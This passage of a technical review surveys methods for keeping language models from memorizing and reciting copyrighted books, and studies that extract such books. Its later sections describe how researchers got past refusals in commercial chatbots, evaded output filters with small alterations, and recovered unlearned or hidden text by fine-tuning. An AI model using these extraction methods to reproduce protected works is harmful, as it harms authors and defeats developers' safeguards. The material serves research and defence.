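Hernández-Cano and colleagues trace these failures to the hash. Their Gutenberg files had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web copies broke the lines elsewhere. An extra space also sometimes changed how the software split the same words into tokens. One different token changes the hash at each of the next 50 positions, so the software skipped different tokens in the two copies, and the model could learn the whole passage by training on both.

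The protection disappears quickly as the number of versions grows. Suppose two editions of a book differ so often that they never share a run of $h$ tokens. Only tokens that the software skips in both editions remain untrained. With $k = 4$, that is 16 of the 256 tokens in the earlier example, instead of 64, and a third such edition would reduce it to four. With $k = 50$, one edition leaves about five tokens untrained, and adding a second would usually leave none. The model would still need to see each version often enough to memorize it.

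Developers can reduce the problem by standardizing spaces, dashes and line breaks before computing the hash, as Hans and colleagues recommend. A shorter window would also help, because the hashes match again sooner after a difference. Neither change removes differences in wording between editions, translations or quotations. A famous novel is likely to exist online in many such versions, so the goldfish loss probably works least well for the books that models are most likely to memorize.

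### Changing the position of a text

Xu and colleagues also tried a method that trains on every token. Their models recalled passages best when the text came at the start of a training sequence, so they put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text in front of each passage they wanted to protect.

This method reduced copying even more than the goldfish loss did. In the model with 8 billion weights, it lowered the Rouge-L score after 128 exposures from 0.965 to 0.181, the level for unrelated text. But the model had still learned a great deal about the exact wording, although its output showed no sign of it. Its perplexity on the protected passages, which is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128.

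At a perplexity of 3.6, a typical 50-token passage has a probability of about 1 in $10^{28}$, which is too low for anyone to extract it by repeated sampling. Still, the result shows that a low overlap score doesn't prove the wording is absent from the weights, and the main evidence for Apertus is also a low overlap score. The researchers tested only greedy decoding. A harder test would put 4,000 tokens of filler before the prompt, to recreate the position where the model learned the passage.

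Batch size, the amount of text the software processes before each adjustment of the weights, had a smaller effect. Among models with 1 billion weights, using the smallest batches instead of the largest lowered the Rouge-L score of frequently repeated passages by up to 0.15. The smallest batches also improved general performance but required four times as many adjustments for the same amount of text.

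### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues let a network memorize text but try to collect what it memorizes in a part that the developer can delete. In their small-scale experiments, 70% of the neurons (small computing units) in certain layers were active for every text. The other 30% were memorization sinks, and each document switched on only some of them. The software chose these sinks using the document's identification number, so repeated copies always used the same ones.

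The method relies on the way that training on one document partly overwrites the exact wording a model has stored from others, while reinforcing general patterns that many documents share. The shared neurons are always active, so they keep losing exact wording. A sink is switched off for most documents, so it can retain the wording of the ones that use it. After training, the developer removes the sinks and keeps the shared neurons.

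An earlier design shows why all the documents need to train the shared neurons. In that design, repeated texts adjusted only one group of neurons and all other texts adjusted only the rest. The model learned more slowly because most of it never benefited from the repeated texts. Removing the first group damaged the model because the remaining neurons had come to depend on it. With sinks, the rest of the network learns to work with different sinks switched off.

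In the smallest experiment, a model saw 100 children's stories 128 times each. Ordinary training brought its loss on them close to zero. With the sinks removed, the loss rose to about two thirds of that of a model that had not memorized them. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. These models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models that had seen the repetitions, and as well as or better than models trained on deduplicated data.

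Closing even half the gap could make verbatim reproduction of a long passage very unlikely. If new text had a loss of 2 per token and memorized text a loss near 0, a loss of 1 would mean a typical probability of 37% per token. A 50-token passage would then have a probability of about 2 in $10^{22}$. But the loss is an average, and individual passages could be much easier to extract. The researchers say they have not yet tested resistance to deliberate extraction.

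The main practical difficulty is labeling, because the developer must know which documents are copies of each other. Deduplication is limited by the same problem. The method still worked when 10% of repeated documents had the wrong identification number, but much less well at 50%. Smaller models also lost more of their general ability than larger ones. The largest run used 2 billion tokens, several thousand times fewer than Apertus, so it's unclear how the method would perform in a commercial model.

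Some newer methods leave training unchanged and suppress recitation afterwards. For example, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, adjust a trained model's internal activity only at the tokens where it seems to be reciting.

### How much of the content survives

The goldfish loss should preserve important facts, because different texts state them in different words and the hash treats each wording separately. If training skips a scientist's birth year in one article, it will probably include it in another. But if a fact appears in only one wording, however often, the model has a one in four chance with $k = 4$ of never training on its most important token. The method should therefore preserve common knowledge better than details found in a single book.

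The evidence on general ability is mostly favorable. Hans and colleagues found no systematic difference between goldfish and ordinary models on a set of standard benchmarks. The goldfish models learned more slowly because fewer of their training tokens counted towards the loss. With $k = 4$, a model needed 26.7 billion tokens, a third more, for 20 billion to count. It then reached nearly the same loss on new text as the ordinary model. With $k = 50$, a model needs only about 2% more tokens.

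Xu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison at a larger size. Their 8-billion-weight goldfish model did slightly better than the ordinary one on most benchmarks, while the smaller goldfish models did slightly worse on several. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two largest models scored 27.0% and 24.5%. Guessing among the four possible answers to each question would score 25%, so this test provides almost no evidence about whether the goldfish loss preserves knowledge.

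Apertus learned enough for such tests to be meaningful, but its developers changed many things at once. The table compares it with other models before fine-tuning. The first column shows the average score on tests of general language understanding, and the second shows the average on tests of factual knowledge.

| Model | Language understanding (%) | Factual knowledge (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
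| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |

The larger Apertus model keeps up on language but is clearly behind on facts. There isn't enough evidence to attribute this to the goldfish loss, because Apertus also left out websites that had opted out, devoted about 40% of its data to languages other than English and, as its developers later concluded, probably adjusted the 70B model's weights in steps that were too small. The developers' small-scale comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goldfish loss either, because it also changed the optimizer and network design.

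Performance may drop more during fine-tuning. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that the goldfish loss reduced memorization to 6.05%, with an average performance gap of 5.18%. A method that penalizes memorizing short phrases did slightly better on both measures, with memorization of 5.45% and a gap of 4.95%.

All these benchmarks measure general ability, and a model could do well on them after forgetting everything in a particular book. Hans and colleagues have more specific evidence from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Models did much better on it when their training data included the repeated Wikipedia passages, and the goldfish models gained as much as the ordinary one. However, BoolQ normally supplies a relevant passage with each question, so the models may have become better at reading encyclopedia articles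 without remembering more facts.

Hans and colleagues also used BERTScore to compare the meaning of the models' continuations with the originals. A model that had not seen the texts scored 5%, the goldfish model 75% and the ordinary model 97%. The goldfish model reproduced none of the texts exactly, but it often wrote something close in meaning. This is the best evidence that the model retains content, but it also means that the model may closely paraphrase its training texts, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

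The goldfish loss does little to hide which works a developer used. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a text tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. One version, which compares the model's loss with how well the text compresses, identified 88.5% of the training passages in a goldfish model with $k = 4$, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other passages. For the ordinary model it identified 99.75%. Unlike differential privacy, the goldfish loss also offers no mathematical guarantee about what an attacker can recover.

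None of these tests measures whether a model retains specific facts found only in the protected text, so the claim that it does is still largely an assumption. Researchers could test it by adding biographies of invented people to the training data, training one model with each loss, and asking both models where those people were born and what they did.

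## Mathematical guarantees against copying

Tests of the goldfish loss cover only the prompts that researchers tried. Some researchers have therefore looked for methods with a provable upper limit on the chance of copying.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed comparing a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a given copyrighted work. The safe model could reproduce a passage from that work only by luck. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, measured the odds that a model trained only on openly licensed text would reproduce a typical 50-token passage from a protected book. The odds were about 1 in $10^{69}$.

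A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work $C$, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) \le 2^{k}\, P_{\text{safe}(C)}(y \mid x)$$

where $P_{\text{safe}(C)}$ is the probability under a model trained without $C$. Each extra bit of $k$ doubles the permitted gap. With $k = 10$, the real model could be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe one to produce the passage, or about 1 in $10^{66}$.

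The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all the texts that a court would find substantially similar to the work. The proof does not require a definition of similarity, but it is hard to calculate how often the safe model would produce such a text. The guarantee gives little protection if the user pastes a passage into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, because the safe model would copy it too. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

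### Taking the smaller probability

Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and train a model on each half, because training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. For each possible output, their algorithm takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

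Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs. Novel A is in the first half of the data and novel B is in the second.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from novel A | 40% | $10^{-69}$ | $10^{-69}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-69}$ |
| Passage from novel B | $10^{-69}$ | 20% | $10^{-69}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-69}$ |
| New story 1 | 36% | 40% | 36% | 60% |
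| New story 2 | 24% | 40% | 24% | 40% |

The smaller values add up to 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 makes each output at most 1.67 times as likely as under either model, so $k$ is $\log_2(1/0.6)$, or 0.74 bits. Each original model would often reproduce a novel, but the combined model almost never would. The guarantee is strongest when the two models' probabilities are mostly similar.

Vyas and colleagues tested a variant on a small image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training data. The variant takes an output from a model trained on all the data and rejects it if it is much more likely under that model than under either half-model. It rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 images they sampled from the resulting model copied either picture.

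### When one model is certain of the text

The example works because Model 1 gives 60% of its probability to other outputs. If Model 1 were certain to recite novel A, the smaller of the two models' probabilities would be zero for every other output, and after rescaling the combined model would recite novel A too. The theorem would still hold, but $k$ for that prompt would be about 230 bits, which is too large to rule out any output.

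Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that this can happen even when the prompt contains only a work's unprotected ideas. In one example, a request for rhyming advice about proceeding in life returns the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The proof uses an artificial model that looks up works by their ideas, but an ordinary model's output can be nearly as predictable once it has started a memorized passage.

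Language models are especially vulnerable because in practice the software combines them one token at a time, as there are too many possible texts to compare. Suppose Model 1 has memorized a passage and gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%, while Model 2 gives it 10%. The software takes the smaller probability for each token, so the correct token gets 10% and all the others together get at most 0.1%. Rescaling these to total 100% raises the correct token to about 99%. The combined model would then recite 50 tokens about 60% of the time, although Model 2 alone would do so only once in $10^{50}$ attempts.

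Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, avoid this with CP-Fuse, a method that keeps track of the text so far. When one model assigns that text a much higher probability than the other does, CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other model. The researchers tested it on models they had deliberately overtrained, with 50 passes over two separate sets of 3,000 examples, and it reduced copying by a factor of more than 25.

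### Works that appear in both halves

CP-Fuse and the original algorithm both assume that no protected text appears in both halves of the data. If one does, both models may memorize it and give it a high probability, so even the smaller of the two probabilities would be high.

Vyas and colleagues offer a solution for works that appear in at most $m$ documents. If the developer splits the data into $m + 1$ parts and trains a model on each, at least one model is trained without the work. But for a passage quoted on 99 websites, the developer would need 100 models, each trained on about 1% of the data. The developer could instead put every document that contains the passage in the same part, but would first have to find all the excerpts and variant editions. As with the goldfish loss, the protection is weakest for famous books.

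### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is an older and stricter guarantee, which researchers developed to protect personal data. It requires that adding or removing any one document barely changes the probabilities of the models that training might produce. If $M$ is the training method, $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one document, and $S$ is any set of possible models, then

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

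A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and many versions also allow a small extra probability, $\delta$. Developers usually meet this condition by capping each document's effect on the weights and adding random noise during training.

Near access-freeness limits only a model's outputs. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a near access-free model could contain its entire training set in its weights. Differential privacy applies to the trained model itself, so its guarantee holds however many prompts someone tries, and even if they inspect the weights.

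Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If $g$ documents contain the same passage, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{g\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one copy can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but ten copies can make it about 22,000 times as likely. That increase is still harmless for a passage with odds of 1 in $10^{69}$, and if $\delta$ is zero, the limit becomes meaningless only at about 160 copies. But $\delta$ also grows with the number of copies. If it starts at one in ten billion, it exceeds 100% at 24 copies, which a popular novel could easily pass, and the guarantee then sets no limit.

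The noise also makes training more expensive and the model less capable. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same data mixture as Google's Gemma 2. The model was the largest open-weight model trained this way when it came out late that year, but is far smaller than leading models.

### Limits that add up over many requests

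A near access-free guarantee covers one response. Over $m$ responses, the permitted factor can grow from $2^k$ to $2^{mk}$.

Cohen shows how much this can matter with an artificial example. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, while the real model's answer to prompt number $j$ leans slightly towards the $j$th bit of the training data. With $k = 0.1$, the real model can return the correct bit 53.6% of the time, and repeating the prompt about a thousand times would reveal the bit with 99% confidence. A user could recover the whole dataset by doing this for every bit. The model still satisfies the definition of near access-freeness, so that definition alone cannot rule out verbatim copying.

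Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's *VA3* (2023) attacked image generators by repeating a request and keeping the output closest to a copyrighted image. Cohen reports that this raised the rate of infringing images from 0.4% to 13.6%, or from 8.5% to 77.4% with prompts optimized for the attack. The test used a modified version of Vyas and colleagues' algorithm, so the results are strong but not conclusive evidence against the original.

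A single long answer can also use up the limit. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a powerful model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method follows the powerful model as closely as it can within a set allowance for diverging from the small one. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens, and the method starts with less if the prompt looks memorized.

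This method doesn't require retraining or dividing the powerful model's data. A study by He and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, using a licensed model with 1.8 billion weights. At settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, web searches supported 53% of the claims in generated biographies, compared with 9% for the licensed model alone. Generation was about 10% slower.

The mathematical guarantee is much less impressive. Vijayavallabh calculates that at the published setting, a 200-token answer has a total allowance of about 870 bits. Reproducing a typical 50-token passage takes only 230 bits, and the allowance was large enough to reproduce any of the 758 protected passages in the test. Even at a sixth of that allowance, the guarantee permits a 63% chance of reproducing a typical passage, because it limits the average divergence instead of the worst case. In these tests,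 anchored decoding reproduced protected text only at settings where the guarantee no longer placed any limit on copying. The method may therefore work well at looser settings, but the evidence for that is experimental.

Vijayavallabh instead has the licensed model write $n$ complete drafts and another program choose one. Any given text is then at most $n$ times as likely as it would be with a single draft. With 64 drafts, $k$ is 6 bits, whatever the length of the answer. But the drafts can be no better than what the licensed model can write, and the largest licensed model that passed vetting had 7 billion weights. The guarantee also requires giving up most of what the copyrighted books could have taught the model.

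### Does the definition match the law?

Near access-freeness is based on how plaintiffs usually prove copying in court, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are similar. Independent creation is lawful, even if two poets who have never read each other write the same poem. Vyas and colleagues argue that a model offers similar assurance if it behaves much like one trained without access to the work, but they leave open whether courts would accept this.

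Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) reject the analogy in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* because someone who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Cohen agrees, since the real model had access to the work. The guarantee can therefore help a developer only by making infringing outputs rarer.

The low probability of such an output is also irrelevant once it exists. Chiba-Okabe (2024) points out in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* that a judge can compare the two texts directly, and the low odds of a match beforehand don't make them any less similar.

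Chiba-Okabe also raises an ethical objection. If a model is almost equally likely to produce a text with or without access to the original, a close match is poor evidence that the developer trained on the original. Suppose other evidence suggests a 20% chance that the developer did. With $k = 0.1$, a close match could raise that chance to at most 21%, which would hurt an author who has no other way to find out whether their work was used. With $k = 10$, the limit is 99.6%, so the objection applies only to guarantees much stricter than the practical ones. Training records can also show directly which works were used, as they did for the books in *Bartz*.

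### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both guarantees restrict the wrong things. A mathematical limit on a work's influence makes no exception for facts, ideas or fair use, such as 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", which took a substantial part of the original song.

A serious objection to differential privacy is that it can keep a model from learning facts as well as wording. Suppose only one book gives a person's date of birth, and a model trained without that book would guess the date correctly once in 30,000 attempts. With $\varepsilon = 1$, training on the book could improve those odds only to about 1 in 11,000.

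Near access-freeness can be more selective, because a fact takes far fewer bits than a passage. The date needs about 15 bits, so a limit of $k = 20$ would let the model state it while keeping the chance of reproducing the 50-token passage at about 1 in $10^{63}$. A parody that borrows heavily from one song would need many more bits, so the limit would probably block it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues consider letting the safe model learn permitted uses from the song. This would help only if every other safe model learned them too, because the real model must stay close to all the safe models.

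They also raise the opposite objection, that a model can infringe a work it was not trained on. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits alone could reproduce what was original in the photograph.

Cohen accepts both objections but denies that anyone is trying to replace copyright law with a formula. A developer who wants to prevent infringement can tolerate a rule that blocks some lawful outputs, but not one that allows unlawful ones, so the objection about derivative works is the one a better definition must address.

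In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that researchers should assess copyright risk from a model's outputs and not treat memorization as infringement. Near access-freeness also concerns outputs, so the two sides now agree that outputs should be examined. They still disagree about how well a probability can indicate infringement, which depends on which elements of a work the law protects.

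### Cohen's clean-room definition

In a clean-room project, engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it must do, without seeing the original. Cohen applies this idea to people who use a model. The definition uses a hypothetical scenario in which a user has the same knowledge and behavior, but the model was trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. The user is "blameless" if, in this scenario, the chance of producing something substantially similar to that work, or to any other work missing from the data, is at most a small number $\beta$. A training method is clean if every user who meets this condition for all copyrighted works has at most a chance $\kappa$ of copying any of them with the real model.

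This definition covers everything a user does with the model, including repeated requests and prompts built from a work's ideas. Cohen proves that differential privacy satisfies it if no more than one training document contains or derives from any given copyrighted work. The data could include Goldsmith's photograph or one of Warhol's portraits, but not both. If the data gives access to $N$ copyrighted works, the guarantee is

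$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\beta + N\delta$$

Cohen imagines someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying. With $\varepsilon = 5$, $N = 200{,}000$ and $\delta = 0$, the formula requires $\beta$ to be at most about 3 in a billion. (Cohen gives about one in a million, apparently leaving out the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$.) A novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion would need a $\beta$ of at most about 3 in $10^{17}$. Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve a $\beta$ of one in a million or one in a billion. Only the lower of these would be enough for the toast, and both are far too high for the novel. The formula gives a pessimistic estimate because it adds up the risk for every work in the data, including those on unrelated subjects.

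Cohen thinks assembling data this clean is hopeless for training a large model from scratch but feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of documents. That could be enough to fine-tune an existing model, although the guarantee would not cover what the model had already memorized. Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, and Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that they seem to do so every day.

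Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule for deciding who pays when a model's output infringes. The developer would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could check. Users would not have to prove how they wrote their prompts, and developers could reduce their liability by removing more duplicates.

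## Blocking reproduction after training, and what extraction studies recover

If a model has memorized a book, its developer can try to keep the text from users by filtering the output, training the model to refuse, or making it forget the book. All three cost less than training a new model, but researchers have found ways around each.

### Output filters

*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes an output filter that looks up each short run of output tokens in an index of the training data. If the run is there, the model generates new tokens until nothing matches. The index can be a Bloom filter, a compact table that stores fingerprints of the runs instead of the text. It never misses an indexed run, but it occasionally flags one that isn't indexed.

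Output filtering works well against exact copies but poorly against slightly altered ones. Suppose a filter blocks any run of 50 tokens that matches a protected book. If the output differs from the book at every 50th token, no matching run is longer than 49 tokens, so the filter allows a text that is 98% identical to the original. Checking shorter runs would catch this text, but would also block stock phrases and lawful quotations. Having the model generate new tokens after a match can even create near-verbatim copies, because the model may change one word and then return to the original text.

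*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports this weakness in a commercial product, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions matching existing code, but memorized code still got through when the model changed the capitalization or spacing, or made a small mistake.

A filter also protects only the works in its index. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) infers from slow and interrupted responses that OpenAI was filtering some New York Times articles but not others. The filter was effective against word-for-word copies of the articles it covered. A blocked answer doesn't prove that the model had memorized anything, because the researchers could also set off the filter by asking the model to repeat an article they had supplied.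 The study therefore goes too far in calling such a filter an implicit admission that the model generates infringing text.

A developer may have to keep a copy of a book to block its reproduction. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice giving a book's title and the position of the match. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves users. That is plausible, although a filter can also use fingerprints of the text instead of full copies.

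Filters that match words cannot detect when a model copies a plot or a character. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li et al., 2023) suggests filters that estimate whether an output is transformative, but acknowledges that the legal standard is too vague to program exactly.

### Refusals and unlearning

Developers also train chatbots on examples of good answers, which can include refusals to recite copyrighted text. This makes a refusal the most likely response to requests that resemble the examples. The training doesn't specifically target the stored passage, and a request in a different form may still produce it. Henderson and colleagues got past whatever protection OpenAI had for *Harry Potter* at the time with one instruction.

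Unlearning, a more ambitious approach, adjusts a trained model's weights to remove what it learned from a particular work. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by shifting the weights to make each token of the work less likely. Because the model uses the same weights for all its other output, shifting them too far damages the whole model.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) shows how difficult it is to make a model forget some texts while keeping its knowledge of others. It uses MUSE, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on a collection of books and then try to make it forget some of them. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on knowledge of the books it was supposed to remember. A gentler method called NPO avoided this collapse, but one version left verbatim recall of the books it was supposed to forget at 54.4 out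 of 100.

MUSE also treats remaining factual knowledge of the forgotten books as a failure, but a developer who wants to keep a book's content and suppress only its wording would count that knowledge as a success. Other unlearning research also aims to remove both content and wording. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) tried to remove all knowledge of the *Harry Potter* novels from a model, and found that machine-written textbook chapters worked better for this than excerpts from the novels. Unlearning in this form is therefore poorly suited to suppressing a book's wording while keeping its content.

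Even when unlearning seems to work, the material is often still recoverable. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods and found that further training raised the model's recall of forgotten material in every case, even when the new text had little to do with it. More closely related text restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones, but about different people or things, can also bring the forgotten information back. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) changed only the prompts, with no further training, and recovered between 30.7% and 54.4% of supposedly forgotten knowledge, on average, across six unlearning methods.

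These tests mostly concern answers to questions, so they are weaker evidence about long passages. If a model recovers forgotten material after further training on text that contains it, the model may be learning it again. Recovery shows that the material was still in the weights only when the new text could not have supplied it.

### Extracting books from commercial systems

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested how well the safeguards on commercial systems protected whole books. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven were under US copyright, including *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *Beloved* and two *Harry Potter* novels, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain. Most of the 13 were books that Llama 3.1 70B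 was already known to have memorized, so the results don't represent books in general.

The researchers gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, and the model generated all later text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to overcome their safeguards.

Short matches can be coincidences, so Ahmed and colleagues counted only long passages. Their software finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the output and the book. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The result is near-verbatim recall:

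$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Here $m$ is the number of matching words in the passages that remain, and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book. Words inside the gaps don't count, and the software can miss passages the model produced in the wrong order, so the measure tends to understate how much text the model reproduced.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs leave out the first step, in which the researchers checked whether a system would continue the opening at all.

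| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less of a book. GPT-4.1 produced no long passages of *A Game of Thrones*. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of it, which is still about 3,700 words because the novel is long.

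As a check, the researchers tried the same procedure on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. The procedure failed on every model, as expected if it recovers only memorized text.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models, because they chose different settings for each one to extract as much text as possible, and most of the figures come from a single run. GPT-4.1's low score in the table partly reflects where it refused to continue, and doesn't show how much it had memorized. In the main test, it refused after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers recovered more of the book when they repeated the procedure from the start of each chapter.

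Cost affects whether anyone would use a model this way. A reader would have little reason to pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a novel that costs far less in a bookshop. Gemini's copy cost less than most paperbacks, but it was missing about a quarter of the text.

The researchers told the companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems after the 90 days. Newer models have since replaced all four, and comparable public tests of the new ones are hard to find, so it is unclear how well current safeguards would prevent extraction.

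### Long passages that return after fine-tuning

Customers can often fine-tune a commercial model for their own purposes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 for an ordinary writing task, turning a plot summary into a passage in an author's style. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models received summaries of short excerpts from these books and wrote 100 versions of each excerpt.

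Before fine-tuning, the longest passage GPT-4o copied was 26 words. Afterwards, the longest passages exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, although this figure depends on a disputed measure.

Several controls help to show where the text came from:

- Models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami reproduced passages by many other authors, so the fine-tuning data could not have supplied them. Five randomly chosen pairs of authors gave similar results.
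- Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's when the researchers tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.
- Machine-written stories had much less effect. GPT-4o's longest copied passage from Atwood's novel stayed at 18 words, though Gemini and DeepSeek still produced passages of 64 and 90 words.

Together, these controls are good evidence that the long passages were in the weights before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on real books makes the passages accessible because it resembles the original training.

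It is harder to tell how the developers obtained the text. Eighty of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. Liu and colleagues also searched for the longest extracted passages in two collections of web text, which together hold more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, which they take as circumstantial evidence that the models trained on complete books. But when they ignored differences in punctuation and capitalization, only about 13% had no match. One passage from *Divergent* counted as missing even though it was on a website, because other material interrupted the text. Many of the passages could therefore have come from the web.

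### The dispute over the 85–90% figure

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that the long passages are genuine but rejects the headline figure. Cooper, who also worked on the study of the four commercial systems, wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the fine-tuning results in court.

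The disputed measure counts a word of the book as recovered if it falls within a run of five or more matching words in any of the model's outputs. Cooper objects that five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, since the usual minimum is 50 tokens, about 37 words. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the reported coverage was 20% to 51%, although the model never copied more than 20 words of an excerpt in one answer.

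The summaries are another problem because they can contain names and phrases from the book. Liu and colleagues exclude any run of five words that also appears in the summary, but Cooper points out that a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the summary. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized it.

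Liu and colleagues' paper now includes a breakdown by length that helps to settle how much the objections matter. When the models had been fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. About three quarters of that coverage came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% came from runs of at least 50 words, which therefore covered roughly 3% of a book on average. The longer runs covered much more of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. These figures for long runs are much stronger evidence than the 85–90% figure.

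The paper also estimates how much coverage chance would produce. Coverage averaged 11.1% when a book was compared with what the models wrote for unrelated books, so chance alone doesn't explain the main results. This control doesn't answer the objection about summaries, because a summary of one book doesn't help a model reproduce another. Cooper recommends repeating the whole procedure with books published after the models' training, since any coverage would then have to come from the summaries or from general writing skill.

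Even perfect coverage would not give a reader a usable book, because the matching fragments are scattered through text a hundred times as long as the book, and putting them in order requires the original. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. These points weaken the claim that the outputs could replace the books, but not the evidence that the models had memorized long passages.

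The same study measured how chatbot training affects memorized text. Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after this training, so Liu and colleagues could test both on the same books. Coverage fell from 92% in the original model to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chatbot, and the lower figure is no more than chance would produce. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The measure is still too lenient, but such a large drop and recovery suggests that chatbot training mostly hid the text instead of removing it.

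### What success and failure can prove

A long passage in a model's output proves that the text was in the weights only if the prompt could not have supplied it. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 paper on extractable memorization illustrates this with a method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method works on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but this doesn't show that the model had memorized the remark, because the method also made Llama 2 13B produce a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model was trained.

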